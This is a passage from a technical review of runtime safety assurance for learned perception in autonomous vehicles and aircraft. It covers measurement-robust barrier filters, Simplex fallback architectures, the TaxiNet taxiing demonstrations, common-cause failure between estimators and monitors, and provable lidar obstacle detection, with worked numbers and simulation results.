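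These were single runs in simulation. Dean and colleagues also estimated the constants ℓ by sampling a grid of states, which can miss the steepest change. They note that practical filters often let the optimiser violate the condition slightly, at a high penalty, so that it always returns an answer. The filter then no longer strictly guarantees safety.

### Checking every state that the bound allows

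*GUARDIAN* looks for an action that is safe for every possible state, which avoids adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. It is designed for attacks that alter each pixel of the camera image by up to a known amount.

In every cycle, the filter first runs a verification program that calculates the lowest and highest position and heading the network could output for any image within the attack limit. The filter then widens these ranges by the network's largest error on unaltered images, which gives a box of possible states.

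The filter then uses a precomputed table that gives a value V for each state. V is zero or positive if some sequence of actions can keep the aircraft on the runway despite any permitted disturbances, and negative otherwise. If the proposed steering angle leads to a non-negative V from every state in the box, the filter accepts it. Otherwise it chooses the angle with the best worst-case result.

The safety proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that, near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control helps in every candidate state. The second is that the box of candidate states is too small to reach opposite edges of the set. An engineer can check the first assumption in advance, but the filter has to check the second as it runs.

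The test used TaxiNet's small network on runway images from a flight simulator. An attack that changed pixel values by up to 0.021 drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, despite the 12-degree cap on steering. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway. At one point the box of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge, and the filter could not show that any action was safe for all of those positions. It steered 12 degrees to the right, which moved every possible position, including the true one, in the safe direction. The filter took 0.032 seconds per cycle, about a third of the time available.

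To check the proof, the researchers also simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the boxes. They drew these trajectories from inside the computed bounds, so the result does not show that the bounds cover real images. To show that, an engineer would still need the network's largest error on unaltered images, which is unknown and which an interval observer also requires. A shadow across the runway can change pixels by far more than the attack limit.

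Computing the box in every cycle lets the filter be conservative only where the estimate is vulnerable to large errors. In a second simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. When three landmarks were nearly in line, the same attack caused larger errors in some places, and the filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary there. The filter kept the vehicle safe in all plotted runs, while a version that treated the estimate as correct did not.

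A third simulation compared *GUARDIAN*'s filter with three barrier-based filters on a machine that had to stay between −1 and 1, where sensor errors mattered much more near −1. With sensor errors of up to 0.1, *GUARDIAN*'s filter intervened near −1 but let the machine get close to 1. The measurement-robust filter was safe but more cautious. A filter with a fixed allowance was equally cautious at both ends, and one that tuned its allowance as it ran let the machine go past −1. When the researchers doubled the sensor error, the measurement-robust condition had no solution.

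### When no single action is safe

A large error bound can defeat even a filter that checks every possible state. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a machine that drifts away from zero at a rate equal to its distance from zero, and must stay between −1 and 1. Their barrier condition for this machine, with h = 1 − x² and α = 1, works out to

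1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0

If the estimate is 0 and may be wrong by up to 0.5, any action between −0.25 and 0.25 satisfies the condition for every possible state. If the estimate may be wrong by up to 0.6, the state x = 0.6 requires an action below −0.067 and the state x = −0.6 requires one above 0.067. No action satisfies both requirements, even though the estimate is in the middle of the safe range.

A filter may satisfy its condition at every step and still steer a machine into a situation where no action is safe for every state it could be in. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a machine that had to stay outside an oval region in a plane of position and speed, with estimates of each off by up to 0.5. The controller always chose the smallest action that was safe for every possible state, but from several starting points it reached estimates for which no such action existed.

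They add further barriers that keep the machine where the control action's effect on the margin has a known sign. For the oval region, the machine must commit to one side. A safe action then exists for the class of systems they consider, however large the error bound is. But the proof assumes that the actuators have no limits, and the required action grows as the estimate becomes less certain. The added barriers also exclude part of the original safe set.

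### Filters that respect actuator limits

van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, start from what the actuators can do. The designer supplies a simple fallback controller and a small region, such as states near rest, in which that controller can hold the machine despite estimation errors.

In each cycle, the filter predicts where the fallback controller would take the machine over the next few seconds, starting from the current estimate. It draws a tube around that path, wide enough to contain the true state. The whole tube must lie in the safe set and end inside the small region. Among the permitted actions that keep this condition true for the next cycle, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. If its optimiser finds no such action, the fallback controller takes over, and the proof guarantees that this controller can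 keep the machine safe within the actuator limits.

Whether the method is practical depends on how fast the tube widens. In a simulation, an object moving along a line had to stay within 2 units of the origin. The initial estimate could be off by 0.2, and the tube's radius grew to 0.48 by the end of the two-second prediction. As measurements improved the estimate, the tubes became narrower and the filter less restrictive. For nonlinear machines, the general formula makes the tube grow exponentially. With a growth constant of 1 per second, it would become about 20 times as wide in three seconds. Van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may be impractical for some systems.

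They also simulated a spacecraft that had to keep its spin below 0.1 rad/s, with torque capped at 0.03 N·m about each axis. The cap alone could not ensure this, because full torque about either of the two axes with the most inertia would take the spacecraft from rest to the limit in 2.7 seconds. The estimated spin could initially be wrong by 0.02 rad/s, a fifth of the limit. The new filter kept the spin below the limit, but a standard filter of the same kind, which had the same torque cap and treated the estimate as exact, did not.

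The theory leaves out gusts and other disturbances to the machine. In the spacecraft simulation, van Wijk and colleagues assumed the error bound instead of deriving it, and in the moving-object simulation they dropped some terms that the theorem requires. The results therefore support the design, but neither simulation implements the guarantee completely.

### Learning how cautious to be

Obstacles make conflicting actions a worse problem, because some possible states require passing on the left and others on the right. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that *GUARDIAN*, which two of them co-wrote, often failed to get around a single obstacle in time and sometimes hit it. *GUARDIAN* assumes that there is one safe direction, which is not true around an obstacle.

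They propose a compromise with fixed rules. Their filter takes the worst case over all possible states for A and αh, but evaluates B, the effect of the action, only at the estimate, so it can choose a side. The action may still affect the true margin differently from the estimated one. After choosing an action, the filter can calculate the largest possible difference, and if the condition holds by at least that much, the action is safe for every state in the box.

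A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a network that takes the estimate and the error bound and outputs how much to subtract from the barrier condition. Rober and colleagues first trained the network to imitate the fixed rule, then trained it further on simulated runs with penalties for unsafe states and unnecessary intervention, so it learned to subtract less where a smaller margin was enough.

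The filters were compared on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle of radius 0.25 m while keeping its tilt and height within limits. The table gives results from 1,000 runs per setting, with position errors of up to 0.1 m or 0.3 m.

| Filter | Unsafe runs, 0.1 m | Unsafe runs, 0.3 m | Time to goal, 0.3 m | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 0.1% | 17.7% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
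| Self-tuning allowance | 0% | 15.7% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Action safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Fixed compromise | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned allowance | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The filter that checked every possible state also failed to reach the goal in time in 2% of runs at the larger error. The learned version shortened flights by only 0.02 seconds compared with the fixed compromise, so its main advantage here was that it needed less computing time. None of the 1,000 runs had an unsafe outcome, but the true rate of unsafe outcomes could still be as high as 0.3%.

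Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a four-legged robot whose onboard estimate understated the distance travelled by up to 18%. They added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the learned filter and in seven of ten with an ordinary barrier filter. The error bound given to the learned filter covered both the drift and the added error, so these trials did not test what happens when the bound is wrong.

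The learned version has no formal guarantee, and it is no longer a non-learned monitor. Its design limits the damage because the network's output cannot be negative. At worst, the network subtracts nothing and leaves an ordinary barrier filter that treats the estimate as correct. A designer could also impose a fixed minimum allowance, but this would give up some of the speed that the network gained.

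### When the error exceeds the bound

All the worst-case guarantees in this section apply only when the true error stays within the stated bound. Suppose the braking car overestimates its distance to the obstacle by 10 m instead of 3 m, and still underestimates its speed by 1 m/s. The car then starts to brake fully when the obstacle is 37.1 m away, and hits it at about 8 m/s.

Learned estimators make such failures plausible. Yun and Azizan (2025) point out in *ATOM-CBF* that the error can far exceed a fixed bound on inputs unlike the training data. They also note that earlier tests of measurement-robust filters used simple estimators or constant offsets, not deep networks. None of the methods for obtaining error bounds in the second section gives a bound for TaxiNet that holds in all weather.

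A very large bound is not a general solution, as the braking table shows. With bounds of 12 m and 4 m/s, the car needs nearly 30 m of extra room even if every state is checked individually. For machines with dangers on both sides, a large enough bound leaves no acceptable action.

Yun and Azizan instead let the bound vary with a score of how unfamiliar the input is. The score can come from training several networks, typically five, and measuring how much their outputs disagree. On calibration data with known true states, the method finds the largest ratio of actual error to score. During operation, it multiplies each new score by that ratio to set the bound. In simulations of a small racing car with laser scans and a four-legged robot with camera images, the filter kept both systems safe on unfamiliar inputs.

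This evidence comes from simulation and is not a guarantee. The method fails if the networks agree on a wrong answer, because the score is then low and the margin small. Calibration also discards examples with unusual scores so that a few of them do not make the filter extremely cautious. Some of the discarded examples may be ones where the network was wrong but the score was low, and these matter most for safety.

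A designer can also accept a stated probability of failure instead of guaranteeing safety in the worst case. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so a Kalman filter's error has no strict bound. Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, choose an error bound that should hold for an entire run with, say, 95% probability. They shrink the safe set accordingly and add an allowance for random changes in the estimate.

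In one simulation, none of 100 runs stayed safe without a filter, 5 did with a barrier filter that lacked the second allowance, and 76 did with the full method, which was tuned to match an earlier method's 76. More cautious settings reached 99. The calculation relies on a linear model with known noise, so it has the same weaknesses as the Kalman filter. If the covariance is as wrong as it was in the drone recordings, the stated probability means little.

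Simple caps remain useful because they do not depend on the error bound. If a taxiing aircraft is pointing straight along the centreline when its estimate becomes arbitrarily wrong for one second, a 12-degree steering cap keeps it within about half a metre of the centreline and 12 degrees of its original heading. Steering back to that heading takes another second and adds another half metre of deviation. The filter can handle the remaining deviation once the estimation error is back within its bound.

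## Switching to a fallback controller

Caps and safety filters leave the main controller in charge, which works only if errors in its estimate are brief or bounded. If the estimate stays wrong, a monitor can switch control to a fallback controller that doesn't depend on it. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it in *ASTM F3269* to a 1998 paper by Seto and others on safely upgrading control software while a machine is running.

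Simplex has three parts: an untrusted main controller that performs well, a simpler, trusted fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them in every cycle. When the estimator is learned, the untrusted part includes both the estimator and the controller that uses its output. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) repeat a comparison with a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident. They add that always choosing the fallback would be safe but useless, so the hard part is deciding how late the module can switch.

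### The recoverable set and the switching margin

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that this set is smaller than the set of currently safe states because machines have inertia. The braking car in the previous section needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so if it is 30 m from the obstacle at that speed, it has not hit anything yet, but no fallback can stop it in time.

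For that car, the fallback is full braking and the recoverable set consists of the states where the margin h = d − v²/10 is at least zero. With a perfect estimate and instant brakes, the module could wait until h reached zero. In practice it has to switch earlier, because the estimate may overstate h and because the main controller stays in control until the brakes take hold. A common rule shrinks the recoverable set by the fastest possible motion multiplied by one time step. Including the estimation error and the rest of the delay gives

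switching margin = largest overstatement of h + delay × fastest possible fall in h

At an estimated speed of 20 m/s, the earlier error bounds of 1 m/s and 3 m allow the estimate to overstate h by 7.1 m. The module checks the state every 0.1 seconds, and the calculation and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds, so the total delay is 0.5 seconds. The worst the main controller can do in that time is accelerate, at up to 3 m/s² in this car. The true speed could then reach 22.5 m/s, and h falls at a rate of v(1 + u/5), which is at most 22.5 × 1.6 = 36 m/s. The margin is

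7.1 + 0.5 × 36 = 25.1 m

The module must therefore switch at an estimated distance of 65.1 m instead of 40 m. Most of this 25.1 m margin comes from the delay. Waiting for two more checks to confirm a warning would raise the margin to 33 m, while preventing the main controller from accelerating near obstacles would reduce it to 17.6 m.

TaxiNet has no reliable error bound to use in this calculation, so the module should get its state estimate from another source.

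The recoverable set can also be hard to find. According to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), engineers can compute a fallback and a switching rule together when the machine and its limits are linear, but have no direct method otherwise. In nonlinear cases, they have to use an approximation inside the true set, so the module switches in some states where it could have waited. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats this as the main constraint on switching rules.

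On a one-tenth-scale racing car, Musau and colleagues' module repeatedly calculates every position the car could reach over a short time if it followed the main controller's command, which avoids computing the set in advance. The module switches to the fallback controller if any of those positions touches an obstacle or another car's predicted path.

### Black-Box Simplex

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches to the fallback controller. In the first, engineers verify the controller thoroughly in advance. The second assumes nothing about the controller and relies on always having a recently computed safe trajectory to return to. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex takes the second approach.

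In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command. The fallback controller builds a plan that begins with this command and then brings the machine to safety. For example, a car might pull over and stop, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that do not cross. The decision module tests the plan on a model of the machine. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the module discards it and continues with the plan it stored earlier.

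The module is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow, whatever the two controllers output. A module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to safety, the fallback always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan.

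The check must be correct even if the main controller and the fallback are both wrong, which requires an accurate model of the machine and a correct starting state. A plan must also keep the machine safe indefinitely, including after the plan's last command.

In the first case study, simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Mehmood and colleagues made the controllers unreliable by cutting short the optimisation that computed their commands. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans, but every robot still reached its target. No two robots came closer than 1.724, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

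The second study used simulated F-16 aircraft that all flew toward the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers have mostly analysed ACAS Xu with two aircraft at a time. The table gives the smallest separation when these networks acted alone and when Black-Box Simplex checked their plans against a limit of 1,500 feet (about 460 m).

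| Aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe but forced much larger detours than necessary. With 15 aircraft, the checked plans produced a traffic pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. A real system would need faster or parallel simulation. Otherwise, the module would keep running out of time and reverting to its stored plan, which is safe but may only keep the aircraft circling.

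These studies provide more evidence about bad controllers than about bad estimates. The aircraft simulation used the exact state. For the seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.1 in position and velocity and calculated every position the robots could reach. The calculation took 1.5 milliseconds, but the range of possible positions widened along the plan because nothing corrected the velocity error. If an estimate's error exceeded the assumed bound, the module could accept an unsafe plan.

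### The taxiing demonstration of 2020

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a network's estimate of the centreline offset guided the steering, as in TaxiNet, but the decision module did not rely on that estimate. Collins Aerospace and its partners built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, as part of the DARPA programme that also produced TaxiNet. The designers wanted the monitors to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

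Three monitors estimated the same offset by conventional means:

- The GPS monitor added up the satellite receiver's velocity readings. It was the preferred source.
- The vision monitor looked for the painted centreline with edge and pattern detection. The system used it when GPS was unavailable or had the larger error.
- The inertial monitor added up acceleration readings, and served when the other two were unavailable.

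Errors accumulate when a monitor adds up its readings. A steady velocity error of 5 cm/s would put the GPS monitor 1.5 m off after 30 seconds, and a steady acceleration error of 1 cm/s² would put the inertial monitor 4.5 m off in the same time. The vision monitor's estimate therefore reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor started from the best estimate available from GPS or vision. These resets keep errors from growing, but they can also spread errors between monitors. If the vision monitor locked onto the wrong painted line, its error would carry over to the GPS monitor and possibly to the inertial monitor.

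A selector continually picked the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence. A contingency manager used that estimate to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It based the command on the aircraft's current offset and on the offset at which the aircraft would stop if it braked, which it predicted from stored braking data. This prediction serves the same purpose as a recoverable set, because it accounts for the distance the aircraft covers while stopping.

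The slow command helps avoid unnecessary stops. If the brakes can slow the aircraft by 2 m/s², it needs 6.3 m to stop from 5 m/s but 1.6 m from 2.5 m/s. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, and the system used the result to decide when to resume after a slow or halt command.

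To imitate unexpected failures, the team used poorly trained networks. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both tests the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In the noon test, the manager commanded the aircraft to slow or halt because of its predicted offset. These runs showed that the architecture could work, but they did not measure how often it would miss a failure or stop the aircraft needlessly.

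The severity of this kind of defect depends on the time of day. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of small runway networks that other researchers had trained on images from single times of day. The network trained on morning images had a combined squared error in position and heading of 2.3 on new morning images, 4.7 on afternoon images and 103 on night images. A network trained on all conditions still had an error of 15.7 on night images. If the Collins networks behaved similarly, a night run would have been a much harder test.

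The team wrote formal specifications for the selector and the manager, then used software to generate each component together with a proof that it met its specification. A separate tool checked the contracts between components, which state what each component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. The selector's proof shows that it follows its rule for choosing among the monitors, but not that a monitor's confidence is justified. The selector could therefore follow its rule and still rely on a monitor that was confident and wrong.

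Boeing has continued this work. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the company demonstrated an experimental automated taxi system on a Cessna Caravan in a joint project with the European aviation regulator.

### A pendulum and a rover

A decision module can protect a machine only while the module is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design guards against faults in the main controller but not against an operating-system crash that stops the module or the fallback. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) address this by running the neural network in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another on the same chip. A small supervising program, called a hypervisor, keeps the two virtual machines apart. The researchers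 built two physical systems this way.

Nesti and colleagues used a neural network to balance a pole on the end of a rotating arm, with a conventional linear controller as the fallback. They calculated an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback could bring the pole back upright. From this they derived an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevented rapid switching back and forth.

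When someone pushed the pole, the network drove it toward instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again. Timing was tight, because a new command was due every 4 milliseconds and the full exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds over 10,000 cycles. The monitor also checked for late commands.

This rule had no switching margin. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead, because one bad command could carry the pole beyond recovery before the next check. They omitted the prediction because computing time was limited, their ellipsoid was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also simulated starting points along the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback never failed. This is good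 evidence that the ellipsoid lies inside the true recoverable set, though sampling cannot prove it.

The second system was a wheeled rover that drove down a corridor about 2 m wide. A network set the rover's speed and turning rate from laser distance measurements. The monitor used the same measurements to define three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could continue.

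Nesti and colleagues drove the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s to check that the front zones left enough room to brake. When they threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. They then imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's output, which raised the top speed it commanded from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, and the zones repeatedly limited its speed, but it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

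The side zones were smaller than the front ones because larger zones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. Nesti and colleagues justified the smaller size partly by the network's 1 m/s speed limit, which the simulated attack removed. The successful run is therefore weak evidence that the side zones would be large enough during an attack. Neither system's experiments included a faulty sensor, so they tested the response to bad commands and sudden obstacles but not to a wrong state estimate.

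The two isolated virtual machines had to share the chip's processors and ports, and dividing these up for the rover took several attempts. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that designers must also examine what the separated components still share, including sensors and power, and show that the module detects a hazard early enough for the fallback to act.

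### When stopping is not safe

Paul and colleagues examined a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway just after touchdown, using three cameras, each with its own neural network. They classified both losing the steering data and receiving wrong data as catastrophic. A monitor that only switched off a faulty estimate would therefore still leave the aircraft with a catastrophic failure.

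An aircraft that touches down at 60 m/s and slows by 2 m/s² needs about 900 m to stop. If it points 2 degrees away from the centreline and the fallback brakes without steering, it ends up about 31 m from the centreline, which is off a runway 50 m wide.

A Simplex fallback can keep the machine running instead of stopping it. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a broader rule for such cases, which requires the designer to provide a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe for every condition in which the main function will operate. If either is missing for a condition, the designer must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition.

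For the landing roll, the fallback must be able to keep steering without the cameras. A pilot could do this, and one design that Nagarajan and colleagues present uses the pilot as a second fallback. But Paul and colleagues also consider a version with no one on board who can take over, where the second source of guidance has to be automatic. The objection therefore limits where engineers can use Simplex and shifts much of the design effort from the monitor to the fallback.

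### The cost of unnecessary fallback

Each false alarm takes control away from a main controller that was working. Suppose a monitor checks a taxiing aircraft ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check in 100,000. A ten-minute taxi involves 6,000 checks, so if the checks are independent, about one taxi in 17 would include a needless intervention. Stopping on an active runway can itself be dangerous, because another aircraft may be about to land.

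Engineers therefore measure both missed and unnecessary interventions. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates how well a NASA system protects small aircraft and whether it intervenes unnecessarily. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a vehicle can still complete its route after following a command, which a collision check alone would not reveal.

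Separate thresholds for leaving and resuming normal operation, like those of the pendulum, reduce repeated switching. Intermediate responses also help. The taxiing system could slow down first, and the rover's outer zones limited its speed without stopping it. In Neural Simplex, the fallback passes some information to the main controller to reduce unnecessary switches. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception and extends this cooperation.

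*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids abrupt switches by blending the commands of the two controllers. Blending is difficult to certify, and a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands steers straight into it.

Lazarus (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the switching rule, and it consistently outperformed a rule written by engineers. But a trained rule makes the monitor a learned component. A designer who wanted to use a trained rule and keep the guarantee of a non-learned one could let the trained rule request early switches, while a fixed rule forces a switch at the edge of the recoverable set. The fixed rule would preserve the guarantee, but the trained rule could only add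 switches, not block those the fixed rule requires.

### Whether the monitor is easier to verify

A more basic problem, raised by Cofer, is that engineers may not be able to build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. Nagarajan and colleagues note that these components need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. The architecture would offer little benefit if checking the network's estimate required another equally complex estimator.

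The usual argument for relying on the trusted components is that they have an easier job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, since the fallback does not have to do everything the main controller does. The same holds for a monitor. A position estimate that may be wrong by 2 m is not accurate enough to keep a taxiing aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, but it may be accurate enough to stop the aircraft before it reaches a runway edge 10 m away.

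This reply weakens as the margin for error shrinks. If the edge were 3 m away, an estimate with a 2 m error would leave only 1 m for the delay and the braking. The monitor would then need to be nearly as accurate as the network, and a designer who had such a monitor could steer using its estimates and leave the network out.

The network could still be worth having if the accurate monitor were available only part of the time, but the machine would then need a fallback that can bring it to safety when the monitor is unavailable. A taxiing aircraft that loses GPS can rely on inertial data for the few seconds it takes to stop, but an aircraft that has just touched down needs accurate guidance for much longer.

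Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the fallback in advance, but engineers still have to verify the decision module, the model of the machine and the source of the state estimate. For a system that steers by camera, the state estimate is usually the hardest of these to verify, because a plan that is safe from the estimated position may be unsafe from the true one.

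## What evidence a monitor may rely on

A monitor that checks an estimate against other evidence helps only if that evidence is still right when the estimate is wrong. If a single fault corrupts both, which is called a common-cause failure, the monitor may not raise an alarm, because the two wrong values can agree.

### What a monitor and an estimator can share

A learned estimator and its monitor can share a sensor, as the rover's network and monitor did in the previous section. Both would then miss a glass door that reflected no laser light back to the sensor, however good the monitor's software was.

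A shared model of the world is harder to notice than a shared camera or program. Suppose a landing network and its monitor both rely on an airport map that puts the end of the runway in the wrong place. Even if they use different cameras and programs, their position estimates can match and both be off by the error in the map.

A second copy of a program protects against a broken processor but not against a bug, because both copies run the same software. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that duplicate systems do not address such shared faults. Two different programs have the same weakness if both call the same faulty routine to convert angles.

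Programs with no code in common can still contain the same design mistake, because their programmers may misread the same requirement or overlook the same awkward case. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 independently written versions of one program. According to the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. For this program, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99% confidence level.

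### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

The miss rates of a network and its monitor can be multiplied to get their joint miss rate only if their misses are independent. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if one in ten of the network's misses has a cause that makes the monitor miss the obstacle too, the joint rate is at least one in 10,000.

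No experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is very low, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. For a limit of one joint failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way around this when one channel is complex and the other is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. If the simple channel is perfect, it always keeps the system safe. If it isn't, the worst case is that it fails whenever the complex one does. This gives

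probability that both fail ≤ probability that the complex channel fails × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

If the network fails once in 1,000 encounters and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues build on this result in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* and describe the bound as conservative.

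This is a good reason to keep monitors very small. However, an engineer's doubts about the two channels may be linked, for example if both rest on the same questionable requirement. Even a perfect program will give wrong answers if its sensor is blinded, so the sensor needs a separate argument.

### A detector that cannot miss certain obstacles

Bansal and colleagues give the monitor its own perception software and narrow its task so that it doesn't need a second large network. A car that only has to avoid collisions needs to know how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road it must not cross, but not what the obstacle is. In one fatal crash they list, the driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

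One monitor uses a lidar, which measures distances with a rotating stack of laser beams, and an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. In each direction, the algorithm assumes the lowest beam hits the ground. It then works upward, calculating the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is near zero. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees between one point and the next, the algorithm treats the upper point and everything above it as an obstacle.

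When two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface, the line between the two points they hit has a slope of 90 degrees, and the line from the road to the lower point has a slope between 0 and 90 degrees. The slope therefore goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two changes, at least one of which must be 45 degrees or more. That is far above the threshold, so this step of the algorithm cannot miss an obstacle tall enough for two neighbouring beams to hit it.

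The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller. Bansal and colleagues guarantee detection when

height ≥ k × distance + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For the main lidar on the self-driving company Waymo's cars, the exact minimum height stays below 0.5 m out to 75 m. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) first set out this kind of region, and *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts it to an air taxi.

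The guarantee has three other conditions:

- The obstacle must be wide enough not to fit between readings, which means about 18 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. On the Waymo car this excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, unless lower sensors cover that area.
- Every beam that hits something solid must return a reading. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The 75 m range would shrink to 7.5 m in haze, and in dense fog the guarantee would cover nothing.

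A guaranteed detection distance also gives a safe speed. If the car can brake at a, reacts after a delay L and has D metres in which to stop, its highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues' simulated car could brake at 7.5 m/s² and had to detect obstacles 0.75 m high. With an assumed delay of 10 ms, its speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The car could stop from that speed in only 21 m, although its lidar had a nominal range of 100 m. The longest measured running times of the monitor's two programs add up to 48 ms, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s.

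While the car drives, the monitor compares the obstacles it detects with the network's and brakes if the network has missed one that the car could hit before stopping. The researchers tested this in simulation by deleting the network's detections. Below the speed limit, the car avoided collisions as often as a car that braked from the start of the run, but above the limit it crashed more often.

They also ran the detector on recordings from 16 Waymo drives in clear weather. The recordings contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counting each obstacle once per frame. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by eye and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, so they counted no real misses. This supports the proof in good conditions, but the drives did not test it in rain or fog.

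The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps that filter noise and group points could still discard a real obstacle. The speed guarantee also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the monitor's only emergency response is to brake.

### Certificates from an untrusted controller

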